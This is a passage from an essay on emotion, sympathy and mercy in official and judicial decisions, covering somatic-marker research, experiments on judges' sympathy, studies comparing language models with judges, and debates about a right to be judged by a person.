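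In 1997 Bechara and his colleagues reported that healthy players' bodies reacted to the bad decks before the players knew anything was wrong. The researchers measured players' sweating and regularly stopped the game to ask what they thought was going on. By about the tenth card, the ten healthy players had begun to sweat more just before drawing from deck A or B. They mentioned a hunch about these decks only around card 50, when they had already started to choose better. By about card 80, seven of them could explain the difference. The six patients never sweated more before drawing from the bad decks. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them.

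*Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains that Bechara's team credited the healthy players' success to implicit emotion. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected that the team's questions were too vague, because someone asked only to say what she knows about a game may not mention a half-formed idea. They asked players to rate each deck and estimate what it would win or lose them. Players who were choosing well could nearly always give answers that explained their choices, often much earlier than in Bechara's study, so their success could be explained without an unconscious signal.

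Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating in their main experiment, so bodily signals might still have come before this early knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both sweating and knowledge, asking players about the decks after every ten cards. Players improved once they knew enough to guide their choices. Before then, their skin did not respond differently to good and bad decks.

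The patients may also have failed because they had trouble changing their minds. The first eight cards in deck B win 100 each without any loss, and the loss of 1,250 comes on the ninth, so players first learn that B is good and then have to unlearn it. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that large losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. Many healthy players also like deck B, perhaps because its losses are so rare, so preferring it is a doubtful sign of brain damage.

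The body itself does not seem essential either. People have played the game normally despite spinal injuries that cut off much of the feeling from their bodies. According to a recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the evidence against an important role for bodily feedback in emotion is overwhelming. Damasio can answer that the brain simulates the bodily state, but that makes his hypothesis much harder to test, because a missing bodily signal no longer counts against it.

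According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, defenders also reply that Damasio never claimed that markers had to be unconscious or that they replaced reasoning, and that other kinds of evidence support him. That is fair, but it gives up the most striking claim of the 1997 study, that the body reacts to the bad decks before the person knows they are bad. There is still good evidence that the ventromedial cortex helps people assign value to options and act on it, and that people with damage there can make ruinous choices with their intelligence intact. The three patients who could name the bad decks and still drew from them illustrate this better than the sweating does, although three is a very small number.

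### Moral judgement after the same damage

In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Damasio and others gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, to healthy people and to patients with damage elsewhere. In the hardest dilemmas, someone could save several lives only by directly killing one person. For example, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they find them, and a parent can keep everyone hidden only by smothering a crying baby. The ventromedial patients approved of such acts considerably more often than either other group.

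They still cared about right and wrong in general. They gave ordinary answers about less direct kinds of harm, and they agreed with everybody else that it is wrong to kill a baby simply because it is unwanted. Their answers differed mainly when a strong aversion to an act conflicted with the number of lives it would save.

Koenigs and his colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in these dilemmas, but their experiment does not settle whether the normal judgement is right. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, could say that the injury had removed a bias against saving more lives. Someone else could say that horror at smothering a child correctly reflects a limit on what people may do to each other, and that the patients could no longer feel that limit.

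These patients weren't free of emotion either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. They seem to have kept their anger, or lost some control over it, while their aversion to hurting people weakened. An attempt to remove emotion from decisions could therefore remove some emotions and leave others. An official who lost pity but kept resentment would probably be worse for claimants than either Weber's ideal or an ordinary clerk.

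### Whether feelings are judgements

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are themselves judgements of value, about things that matter to a person's life and that the person does not fully control. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to contrast emotion with judgement. She describes her grief for her mother as the judgement that someone of enormous importance to her was gone for good. On this view, an emotion can be mistaken, and other people can argue with it.

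In her analysis, compassion contains three judgements: that someone is suffering seriously, that the person did not bring it on herself or is suffering out of proportion to her fault, and that her good matters. A clerk who pities the woman with the late claim can check the first two against the letter. Thirty-three days in hospital is serious, and she presumably did not choose to be ill. If the clerk learned that the letter was forged, the pity ought to stop. Irritation at the fourth late claim of the afternoon fails the same kind of check, because this woman had nothing to do with the other three.

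A common objection is that some feelings survive a change of mind. A nervous passenger can believe that the plane is safe and still be terrified. Nussbaum answers that people can hold contradictory judgements, and that those formed in childhood are hard to change. This answer stretches the word "judgement" a good deal. Officials need only the weaker claim that most emotions involve beliefs one can examine before acting on them.

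Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* (2016) criticises empathy in the sense of feeling what another person feels, which is narrower than compassion. The book is therefore less opposed to this kind of view than is often assumed. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People empathise more readily with those who are near, attractive or similar to them. In one experiment he discusses, football fans' brains responded less to the pain of a rival team's supporter than to a fellow fan's.

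Empathy also doesn't reliably increase with the number of people in need. In a 2005 study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people gave more to save one sick child whose name and photograph they had seen than to save a group of eight such children. Empathy can also lead people to act unfairly even when they know the rules. In 1995 Daniel Batson and his colleagues told people about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment, and let them move her ahead of children who needed treatment more or had waited longer. About a third moved her up when Batson asked them to stay objective, and about three-quarters did when he asked them to imagine her feelings.

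A clerk who shares the hospital patient's distress may spend an hour on the patient's letter while forty other claims wait. Those claimants may be just as ill but haven't written such good letters.

Bloom's alternative to empathy is compassion, meaning caring about people without feeling their pain, combined with reasoning about how to help them. He relies partly on work by the neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki, in which training people to share others' suffering left them distressed, while training them in compassion made them feel better and more willing to help. Nussbaum largely agrees about empathy, pointing out that a torturer may be very good at imagining his victim's pain. So she and Bloom disagree more about how much reasoning can do without emotion than about which emotions officials should have.

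The best reply to Bloom is that somebody has to care about a problem before anyone will calculate how to solve it, and people often start to care because of one case. They can then look up the numbers and correct the bias. Bloom could accept this and conclude that charity appeals should use single cases but whoever allocates the money should not see them. The best reply to Nussbaum is that checking whether pity is right requires a standard of what is serious and who is at fault, and an official who has that standard might as well apply it directly. Nussbaum would answer that people could not have formed the standard if illness and loss had never moved them. She may well be right about how people acquired it, but once they have it, a person or a program could perhaps apply it without feeling anything at the time.

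Anger often responds to real injustice, but it is usually directed at a person. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Nussbaum argues that ordinary anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, which repairs nothing. She approves only of anger that turns at once to preventing the next wrong. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan replies that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it does no good, and that asking victims to give it up for practical reasons adds to the wrong. Her reply is stronger for victims than for officials. Dutch parents had reason to be angry about the childcare debts. The earlier anger about benefit fraud, which helped produce the harsh policy, was also a response to real fraud, but the policy harmed families who had defrauded nobody.

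### Judges and litigants they like

Judges promise to keep their feelings about litigants out of their decisions. Sonia Sotomayor told the Senate before joining the US Supreme Court that the law, not the heart, compels conclusions. William Brennan, an earlier justice, was one of the few to disagree. He credited one of his best-known opinions, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), to empathy with people who might wrongly lose their welfare payments. The decision requires officials to offer recipients a hearing before stopping their payments.

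Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested whether judges keep this promise. Between 2008 and 2013 they gave judges at training events short hypothetical cases. Each case had two or more versions, which posed the same legal question but described the litigant differently, and each judge saw one version chosen at random.

In one case, 508 judges had to decide whether a man from Peru had forged an identification document by pasting a forged US visa into his genuine passport. Some read that he wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. Others read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down a thief. Of those who answered, 44 per cent ruled against the father and 60 per cent against the man hired by the cartel, though motive has no bearing on what counts as forgery. The federal judges also chose a sentence, for which motive is a proper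 consideration. They could have limited their sympathy to the sentence, but they also let it affect how they read the law.

The gap of 16 percentage points is troubling, but it also suggests that most of the judges would have ruled the same way for either man, even though the two were very different. Political party made no detectable difference. New judges ruled against both men more often than experienced ones did, but the men's stories affected both groups about equally.

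In a second case, police had caught a defendant with marijuana, and he got a doctor's statement only after his arrest. The judges had to decide whether a statement obtained so late could protect him under a hypothetical medical-marijuana law. Eighty-four per cent accepted it when the defendant was a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer, and 54 per cent when he was an unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures who was on probation for beating his former girlfriend. The figures were 76 and 74 per cent among Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials, and 81 and 38 per cent among New York's criminal judges, though both groups were small. The comparison is also harder to interpret than the one about visas, because the law applied only to a "serious or debilitating" condition. Some judges may have doubted that mild seizures qualified, although the researchers asked only about the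 timing of the doctor's statement.

A third experiment suggests a remedy. Minnesota judges considered a city's policy of strip-searching everyone it put in jail. When the plaintiff sued alone, 84 per cent ruled for a student arrested at a protest and 50 per cent for a violent robber. When the plaintiff sued on behalf of everyone the city had searched, 65 per cent ruled for the student and 51 per cent for the robber. The gap shrank from 34 points to 14, perhaps because the second version reminded judges that the ruling would also apply to people unlike the student. This is close to what Bloom recommends, although the evidence that suing for a group made the difference was only marginally significant. An earlier version, in which 60 Ohio appellate judges read about either a robber or a nun, found no reliable effect of sympathy, and the nun did slightly worse.

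Wistrich and colleagues could not observe what the judges felt. Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, accepts that the experiments show the "affect heuristic", the habit of letting a general liking or disliking settle an unrelated question. She denies that they show much about judicial emotion more broadly, and thinks the choice between heart and head is a false one. Compassion based on the facts of a case differs from a warm feeling towards accountants. These judges were deciding questions to which the facts about the litigant were irrelevant, so the study can't show whether emotion helps when such facts are relevant, as illness is to whether someone had "good cause" for a late claim.

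### A model as an appeal judge

Spamann and Kloehn (2016) tested judges with longer and more realistic materials in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the conviction and whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, but MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017) reports that it had no detectable effect, while the defendant's portrayal had a large one.

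In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Law students in an earlier study had shown the same pattern. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that a language model drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel would rule, and also told it outright to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

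The 32 judges were split into four groups of about eight, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The precedent was also weak, so a judge who gave it little weight wasn't necessarily ignoring the law, and the model may even have followed it too closely. The effect of sympathy is harder to excuse, since the defendant's character had no bearing on the legal issue.

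### Choosing between two states' laws

Posner and Saran's second comparison used a duller problem, in which sympathy did not matter. After a car accident that involves more than one American state, a court must decide which state's law to apply. The older approach is a firm rule that the court applies the law of the place where the injury happened. The newer one is a looser standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

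Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. They varied what the law required, whether it was a rule or a standard, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a summary for a law blog, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, and that those meant to apply the modern standard tended to follow the old rule.

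In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. According to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52 per cent of cases. Like the judges, the model did not favour the more sympathetic party. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 per cent, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50 each.

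A judge choosing at random between two states' laws would be right about half the time, so 52 per cent is surprisingly low for experienced judges with nearly an hour to think. GPT-4.1 also did not judge this question well, despite having no feelings, so the absence of pity does not explain why GPT-5 scored 100 per cent.

### Why the same result counts for either side

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that anyone who thinks judges should apply only the text of the law ought to welcome a machine that does this better than judges do. On this view, the judges' 52 per cent is a failure rate. He imagines a country whose elected legislators write the laws and whose official language model, Judge.AI, applies them. People could also find out from it in advance how it would rule, which would restore the predictability that Weber valued.

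Posner draws the opposite conclusion from the results. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he notes that law students are formalists too and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If judges become less strict with experience, strictness may be a flaw that comes from inexperience. He adds that models learn from published opinions, which give the official account of how judges decide but omit much of what influences them. Computertrends quotes him and Saran as saying that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result.

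The numbers can't settle this, because "correct" here means what the law requires, and the dispute is about whether judges should always do what the law requires. The details of the experiments are relevant, though, because the judges' departures from the law would be easier to defend if they followed something worth caring about. In the war crimes case, they followed the defendant's character. If the conviction was unjust, it was unjust to an unpleasant defendant as well, so leniency only for the likeable one is hard to call wise. In the accident case, they did not follow sympathy at all. A standard leaves judges some freedom, and some departures may have been deliberate, perhaps to help an injured plaintiff. But some of the 48 per cent is probably just error, because Spamann and Klerman found the decisions less predictable than expected even under seemingly clear rules, and Posner said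 in his lecture that some judges made factual or legal errors.

The result for the models is also narrow. Posner and Saran could score GPT-5 at 100 per cent because the accident case had an answer they could mark, but many disputes reach appeal courts because lawyers reasonably disagree about the answer. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that language models' interpretations of disputed words were unstable and differed from those of human readers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of sentencing, found that every model it tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and treats this as a sign of greater accuracy. The study is good evidence that models are less noisy than judges, but it can't show that they are less biased, because the judges' average may itself be too harsh or too lenient.

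### Responding to suffering without feeling it

The strongest argument from emotion against machines is that a system without feelings will overlook what feelings respond to, such as pain or unfair treatment. This doesn't automatically follow, since a smoke alarm responds to smoke without being afraid of fire. In a decision, feelings draw attention to a fact, give it weight against other considerations, and get people to act. The argument depends on whether something else could do these things.

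Attention is probably the easiest of these to replace. A language model can find the discharge date in a hospital letter as easily at the end of a long afternoon as at the start. It can also learn a good deal about what people consider unfair. Arbel (*The Silicon Reasonable Person*, 2025) compared models with people on legal questions about whether someone had acted reasonably, and found that some models reproduced much of the pattern in the human answers, including people's attention to social cues.

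Weighing a legal rule against a just result is harder for machines. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In each case, the rule conflicted with the just result. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to decide by justice. Requiring the models to give reasons barely changed this. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

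These results weaken the claim in Posner and Saran's summary that formalism is deeply embedded in the model. A model that decides by justice when told to can evidently recognise an injustice. These models did badly at giving both considerations some weight in the same case without being told how much. The late claim requires this, because a clerk must decide how much a month in hospital counts against eleven days' delay. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-5's score shows how much results can change between models, though the change was towards applying the law more strictly. An engineer could also specify the weight, but somebody would then have chosen it for every claimant at once, as with the cut-off of a risk score.

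Damasio's patients are a rather poor model for emotionless machines when it comes to emotion's third task, getting people to act, though they are often cited as a warning about such machines. Three of them knew which decks were bad and still drew from them. People need something to connect knowing with doing, and that seems to involve emotion. A program that ranks the decks correctly and is instructed to draw from the best one will do so. Its makers supply the connection, so a wrong goal is a greater danger than a failure to act.

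A system without feelings can still copy the mistakes that feelings cause, such as prejudice, if it learns from what people have written. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* gave models and people the same sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent and voted to convict in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for people. But like the human jurors they were biased against white defendants, and they attributed more guilt when there were several allegations. They also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported the assault quickly, which hardly affected people's judgements.

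A model can be swayed by skilled argument as well as by pity. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments swayed every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study*. Judges ought to respond to good arguments, but if a well-written argument wins whether or not the claim behind it is sound, the advantage goes to people who can pay for a good lawyer or whose software writes well. The woman just out of hospital might lose to someone with a weaker claim and a better letter, as she might if a sympathetic clerk were deciding.

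Human feelings and learned models both respond to signs of suffering, such as tears, youth or a hospital's letterhead, and these signs can mislead. A ministry could check by finding out what happened to the people it refused, such as how many lost their homes in the following year, though few offices collect such figures about their clerks. If the program's refusals led to fewer evictions than the clerks' had, among similar claimants and at the same cost, then the program, though it feels nothing, would have responded to hardship better than the clerks did.

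## Mercy, respect and the claim to be judged by a person

Suppose a program decides cases as well as good officials do, even in cases of hardship, and favours nobody. Complaints about errors would no longer apply. Many people would still feel that something was missing when it sent a man to prison or stopped a family's benefits, and they may be thinking partly of mercy.

### The paradox of mercy

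Mercy means treating someone less harshly than justice permits, when they have no right to that leniency. The woman who claimed on day 41 is asking for equity, not mercy, because she thinks refusing her would not serve the purpose of the deadline. A clearer case for mercy is a man who forgot to report three weeks' wages, so the ministry paid him €900 too much. He has to repay the money, and he cannot appeal to the purpose of the law, as she does. But his wife has since died, he has two small children, and the statute lets officials cancel debts. An official who cancels his debt out of concern for him shows mercy.

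The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote *On Mercy* in about AD 55 for the teenage emperor Nero. He describes mercy as restraint by someone with the power to take revenge, and as a superior's leniency in setting an inferior's punishment. Mercy stops short of what the offender could deservedly have received. Yet Seneca says that a wise man never pardons, because pardoning means failing to punish when one ought to. A merciful judge, he says, decides by what is fair and good, without a legal formula, and regards the milder outcome as the most just one.

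These remarks are hard to reconcile. If the milder outcome is the most just, the offender had a claim to it, and mercy is only a kind of equity. If he deserved a harsher one, mercy seems to be a failure to do justice.

The American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy pressed this objection in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. A judge who lowers a sentence because the facts make the offender less blameworthy is doing justice, and calling it mercy adds nothing. If she has any other reason, even a kind one, she breaks her duty to uphold the law. Murphy contrasts her with a private creditor, who may forgive a debt because it is owed to her. The judge punishes on behalf of citizens, so she may waive the punishment only if they have allowed her to.

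Mercy is also hard to reconcile with equal treatment. If the official writes down that she cancels debts for widowed parents of small children, the next widower can demand the same, and her mercy has become a rule that gives people rights. If she decides each case separately, two widowers in the same position may get different answers.

Martha Nussbaum defends Seneca in *Equity and Mercy* (1993). She thinks a judge should follow an offender's life as a reader follows a character in a novel, noticing how circumstances made it hard for him to act well. Seneca examined his own faults every night and forgave himself for them, and Nussbaum thinks that people who know their own weaknesses will judge others less severely. Her judge may still convict, but will tend to give a milder sentence. Murphy could answer that if a terrible childhood makes a man less blameworthy, the court owes him the milder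 sentence. That seems right about many of the cases Nussbaum has in mind, and in those cases what she calls mercy is equity applied to punishment.

Mercy can still be more than equity, because justice often permits a range of outcomes. If four years and six years are both defensible sentences for a burglar, a judge who chooses four out of concern for him does no injustice, and the burglar could not have complained about six. This answers Murphy's charge that mercy breaks the law, but not the complaint of another burglar who gets six years from a sterner judge. Anyone who wants mercy from officials has to accept some noise in their decisions. That noise is easier to accept when the merciful decision places little burden on other people, as with the €900, and harder when mercy goes mainly to people whom officials like. American judges were kinder to a dying accountant than to an unemployed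 teenager, which suggests that mercy would often follow officials' sympathies in this way.

### Whether a machine could be merciful

A program could cancel the widower's debt in several ways. It could apply a rule about widowed parents, but then the legislature has made a kinder law and he has a right to the cancellation. If it cancels one debt in fifty at random, he is only lucky. A model trained on a thousand debts that officials cancelled would come closer to what the official does, because it would respond to his circumstances without a written rule, and he would keep the same €900.

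UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* summarises a February 2026 lecture in which the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued that mercy will be much harder to automate than justice, because legal rules cannot fully explain it. That is a problem for a program made of rules, but rules cannot fully explain a learned model either. The model's problem is that it has no motive. On Seneca's account, a merciful person holds back from a punishment she could have insisted on, and in the ordinary sense of the word she does so for the other person's sake. If a program lowers a man's penalty because his file resembles other files, the result is lenient, but it is a kindness only if the people who set up the program meant it as one.

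They may have meant to. Neither the official nor the program owns the debt, and the official cancels it on the state's behalf. Legislators who care about bereaved families could have a program cancel such debts, and the families would then have received mercy from the legislature, though its members had never heard of them.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) thinks mercy is a poor foundation for a right to have a person decide, because nobody has a right to mercy. But people can have a right to ask for what they have no right to receive. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, gives anyone sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon. If only a person can be merciful, a right to ask for mercy requires a person to hear the request. This right would apply after the decision, however, so a machine could still make the decision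 itself.

### Susienka on bearing the moral weight

Seneca praised Nero for something he said when an official brought him a warrant for the execution of two robbers. Nero had put off signing it, and finally said he wished he had never learned to write. The philosopher Christine Susienka thinks that anyone who makes a grave decision about another person ought to feel its weight in something like this way. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving some decisions to AI would be an injustice even if human experts agreed with every one of them. Her argument about the people affected has five steps:

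1. Some decisions gravely affect a person's life, liberty or health, and whoever makes them often has duties to that person already, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.
2. In these decisions people deserve recognition respect as well as the correct result.
3. Recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision. That person has to endorse it for this individual, understand what it will mean for her life, and take responsibility for it.
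4. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
5. Leaving the decision to an AI system therefore denies the individual respect, even when the decision is right.

The term recognition respect comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who in 1977 distinguished it from esteem for someone's merits. It means giving proper weight in one's decisions to the fact that someone is a person. A judge who thinks a defendant contemptible still owes him this kind of respect, and can show it, for instance, by listening to his defence.

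Darwall's definition doesn't specify when people must give this fact its weight. Legislators might do so in advance, by requiring a benefits program to warn claimants, give reasons and allow appeals. But Step 3 requires somebody to consider each individual at the time of the decision. Susienka gives two reasons for this. The first, which is plausible, is that people stop noticing their responsibility when it is spread across a whole community. The second is that AI judges people by statistics about others, such as those who share their postcode, when each person deserves a judgement about her own case. This is less convincing, since human judges also rely on their experience of similar defendants. Grove and Meehl's example of a patient who wants to know how many people die in an operation also counts against her remark that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability.

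Step 4 may not hold for every future machine. Susienka sees no reason to expect AI systems to become capable of reflection and recognition. She adds that even if one did, people might be wrong to hand their duties to it, because it would not stand in the same relationships as they do. But a judge's relationship to a defendant usually consists of little more than the judge's office. If a state appointed a conscious machine as a judge, the machine would presumably take on the duties of that office.

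Susienka also argues that people who outsource grave decisions damage their own agency. A judge who has to impose a sentence herself must keep asking whether the law is good, and a prediction of what the law requires cannot answer that. Susienka borrows the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy needs citizens with a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and she fears that they will lose it if software works out their preferences and acts for them. This argument depends on what delegation does to people in practice. Deciding cases in person does not guarantee reflection. Dutch judges upheld the ruinous childcare rule for years before their highest court reversed its position.

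She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and that the public should decide which ones. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might be allowed an AI judge if they want one.

### Officials with five minutes

One reply to Susienka is that real officials seldom bear such weight. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan for unemployment benefit appeals in Nevada. An AI tool drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript and the documents, and a human referee reviews the draft and signs it if he agrees. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes a referee can check some dates, but he can hardly think about what a refusal will do to somebody's children. This process probably fails Susienka's standard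 even though a person signs every ruling, and she doubts that a signature is enough.

Many officials who work without AI are just as hurried, including the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. Huq adds that appearing before a hurried official can itself be humiliating. A powerful stranger hears about a person's failings and may dislike her. Someone who must explain a stay in a psychiatric ward might feel that a machine's indifference protected her dignity better.

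Susienka could answer that such officials are failing in their duty and should be given more time. But giving them more time means paying for more officials. Suppose that a ministry receives 100,000 appeals a year and that each official works 1,650 hours. At three hours an appeal it needs about 182 officials, and at five minutes it needs about five. If it can afford 30, they can give three hours each to 16,500 appeals, and the other 83,500 must go to a program or to someone in a hurry. The reply therefore supports saving human attention for the gravest cases, which is roughly what Susienka proposes, and counts against a right that covers every decision but guarantees only an official's signature.

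Another reply is that someone wrongly jailed would have preferred an accurate machine to an attentive judge. Suppose that judges jail 10 of every 100 harmless defendants and a program jails 5. A harmless defendant halves her risk by choosing the program, and few people in her position would turn it down for the sake of respect. Susienka is discussing machines that are only as good as people, so this does not refute her. It does show that there is a limit to how many wrongful jailings we should accept for the sake of respect, and her argument gives no way to work out that limit. On the other hand, people who really are dangerous deserve respect too, and they gain nothing from a more accurate program.

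Feeling the weight of a decision doesn't make it a good one, either. Nero had his mother killed about four years after Seneca praised his reluctance to sign a death warrant, and in 65 he ordered Seneca to kill himself.

### Huq and Tasioulas on a right to a human decision

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas advocates a right to a human decision, as Susienka says. She also names Huq as an advocate, but Huq examined the arguments for a general right and rejected them all.

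Huq argues that no decision is wholly a machine's, because people choose every program's design, goal and training data. The right must therefore require a person to be involved after the program has classified someone. He then questions what that person would add. Programs usually make fewer mistakes than people in the tasks they can do. Nor would a person necessarily make the decision easier to understand, since other people's minds are as hard to see into as a computer, and a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court just as baffling.

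He takes most seriously the argument that a person can listen to facts the program lacked. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into the result. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should be able to reach such an official.

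Huq answers that people who were rightly refused will appeal too, not just people like Taylor. Suppose that a program refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. All 50 appeal, and so do 450 who were rightly refused. If the reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes but wrongly approves 45 of the others, the number of errors rises from 50 to 55. Huq gives a real example from federal sentencing. After the Supreme Court freed judges in 2005 from guidelines that had worked like a simple algorithm, the differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places.

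This shows that review can increase the number of errors, but the number isn't all that matters. In the invented example, 40 people now have homes that the law owed them, and 45 have help they were not entitled to. Many people would welcome that exchange, although Huq rightly points out that helping the wrong applicant may leave less for a needy one. He would prefer to repair the program because that helps everyone who applies later, but Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime.

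Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. People could enforce it in court, and it would include standards of due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese took a similar view in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and expects that the public may one day demand AI decisions. But Huq also says that machines should not make morally charged judgements, which is a large exception. Deciding whether a month in hospital is "good cause" for a late claim looks like a moral judgement, and so does much of sentencing. Huq might therefore keep people in many of the same posts as Susienka would. His reason would be that machines cannot do this work well, so it would no longer apply if they learned to.

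Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises treating ethics as the satisfaction of as many preferences as possible, a habit he finds common among computer scientists and economists. He thinks the way people reach a decision can matter as well as the result. A cancer patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and may not care whether a person or a machine provides it. In a criminal court, though, he thinks people reasonably dread a judge that cannot take responsibility for its sentence.

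In a 2023 article, *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas names the values at risk as explainability, answerability and reciprocity. Better software might explain its decisions, and a minister can answer for them. Reciprocity is harder to supply, because a human judge lives under the law she applies and could one day be tried under it, so sentencing is something citizens do to one another. Tasioulas favours a qualified right to be judged by a person, without ruling out machine judges altogether. The law would keep AI out of some decisions, and in others it would let people opt out of AI or appeal to a person.

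Huq suspects that the demand for a human decision, once other remedies are available, is little more than an aesthetic preference. Juries are a good test of whether he is right. They are slow and expensive, and nobody keeps them on the grounds that they are known to be more accurate than professionals. People who value juries because they think citizens should judge one another already accept something like Tasioulas's reciprocity, while those who would abolish juries if judges made fewer mistakes will probably side with Huq.

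### What people say they want

Two groups of researchers have measured how much people care whether a human or a machine deals with them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans a short story about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a short sentence for manslaughter, depending on the version. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision was made. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

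On average they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and an understandable decision by 0.31. The gap between human and machine was not detectably larger for manslaughter than for the camera, which is some evidence against the view that people want human judges mainly when the stakes are high.

A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found that human judges were rated 0.58 points fairer than algorithms. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30, and the hearing helped the algorithm about as much as it helped the human. Participants thought an algorithm that held a hearing and reached an understandable decision was about as fair as a human who did neither. They saw some value in a hearing before a machine, although The Nation (2026) claims that robot judges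 cannot reproduce the feeling that someone has listened to your argument.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs explained the preference for a human judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. The belief that the judge understood John accounted for 12 per cent, and the belief that he had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. These shares rest on strong assumptions that nobody can fully test. If they are roughly right, many participants did not believe that the algorithm was as accurate as the researchers had said. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate how much people value a human judge when accuracy is equal, and part of the gap might close if people trusted machines more. Both experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot.

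*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 participants, added a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. This removed the fairness gap overall, even when the human barely examined the case, though not completely for every group. If Susienka wants popular support for her argument, this result counts against her, because a person's brief look at the case was enough to satisfy many participants.

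People seem to care more about who is replying when they want comfort. In 2025 Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and their colleagues published nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies to accounts of emotional experiences. AI had written the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered more when a reply expressed shared feeling or care than when it showed only understanding. Participants who suspected that a human had used AI to write a reply rated it lower. When people wanted someone to share their feelings or care about them, they tended to choose a human.

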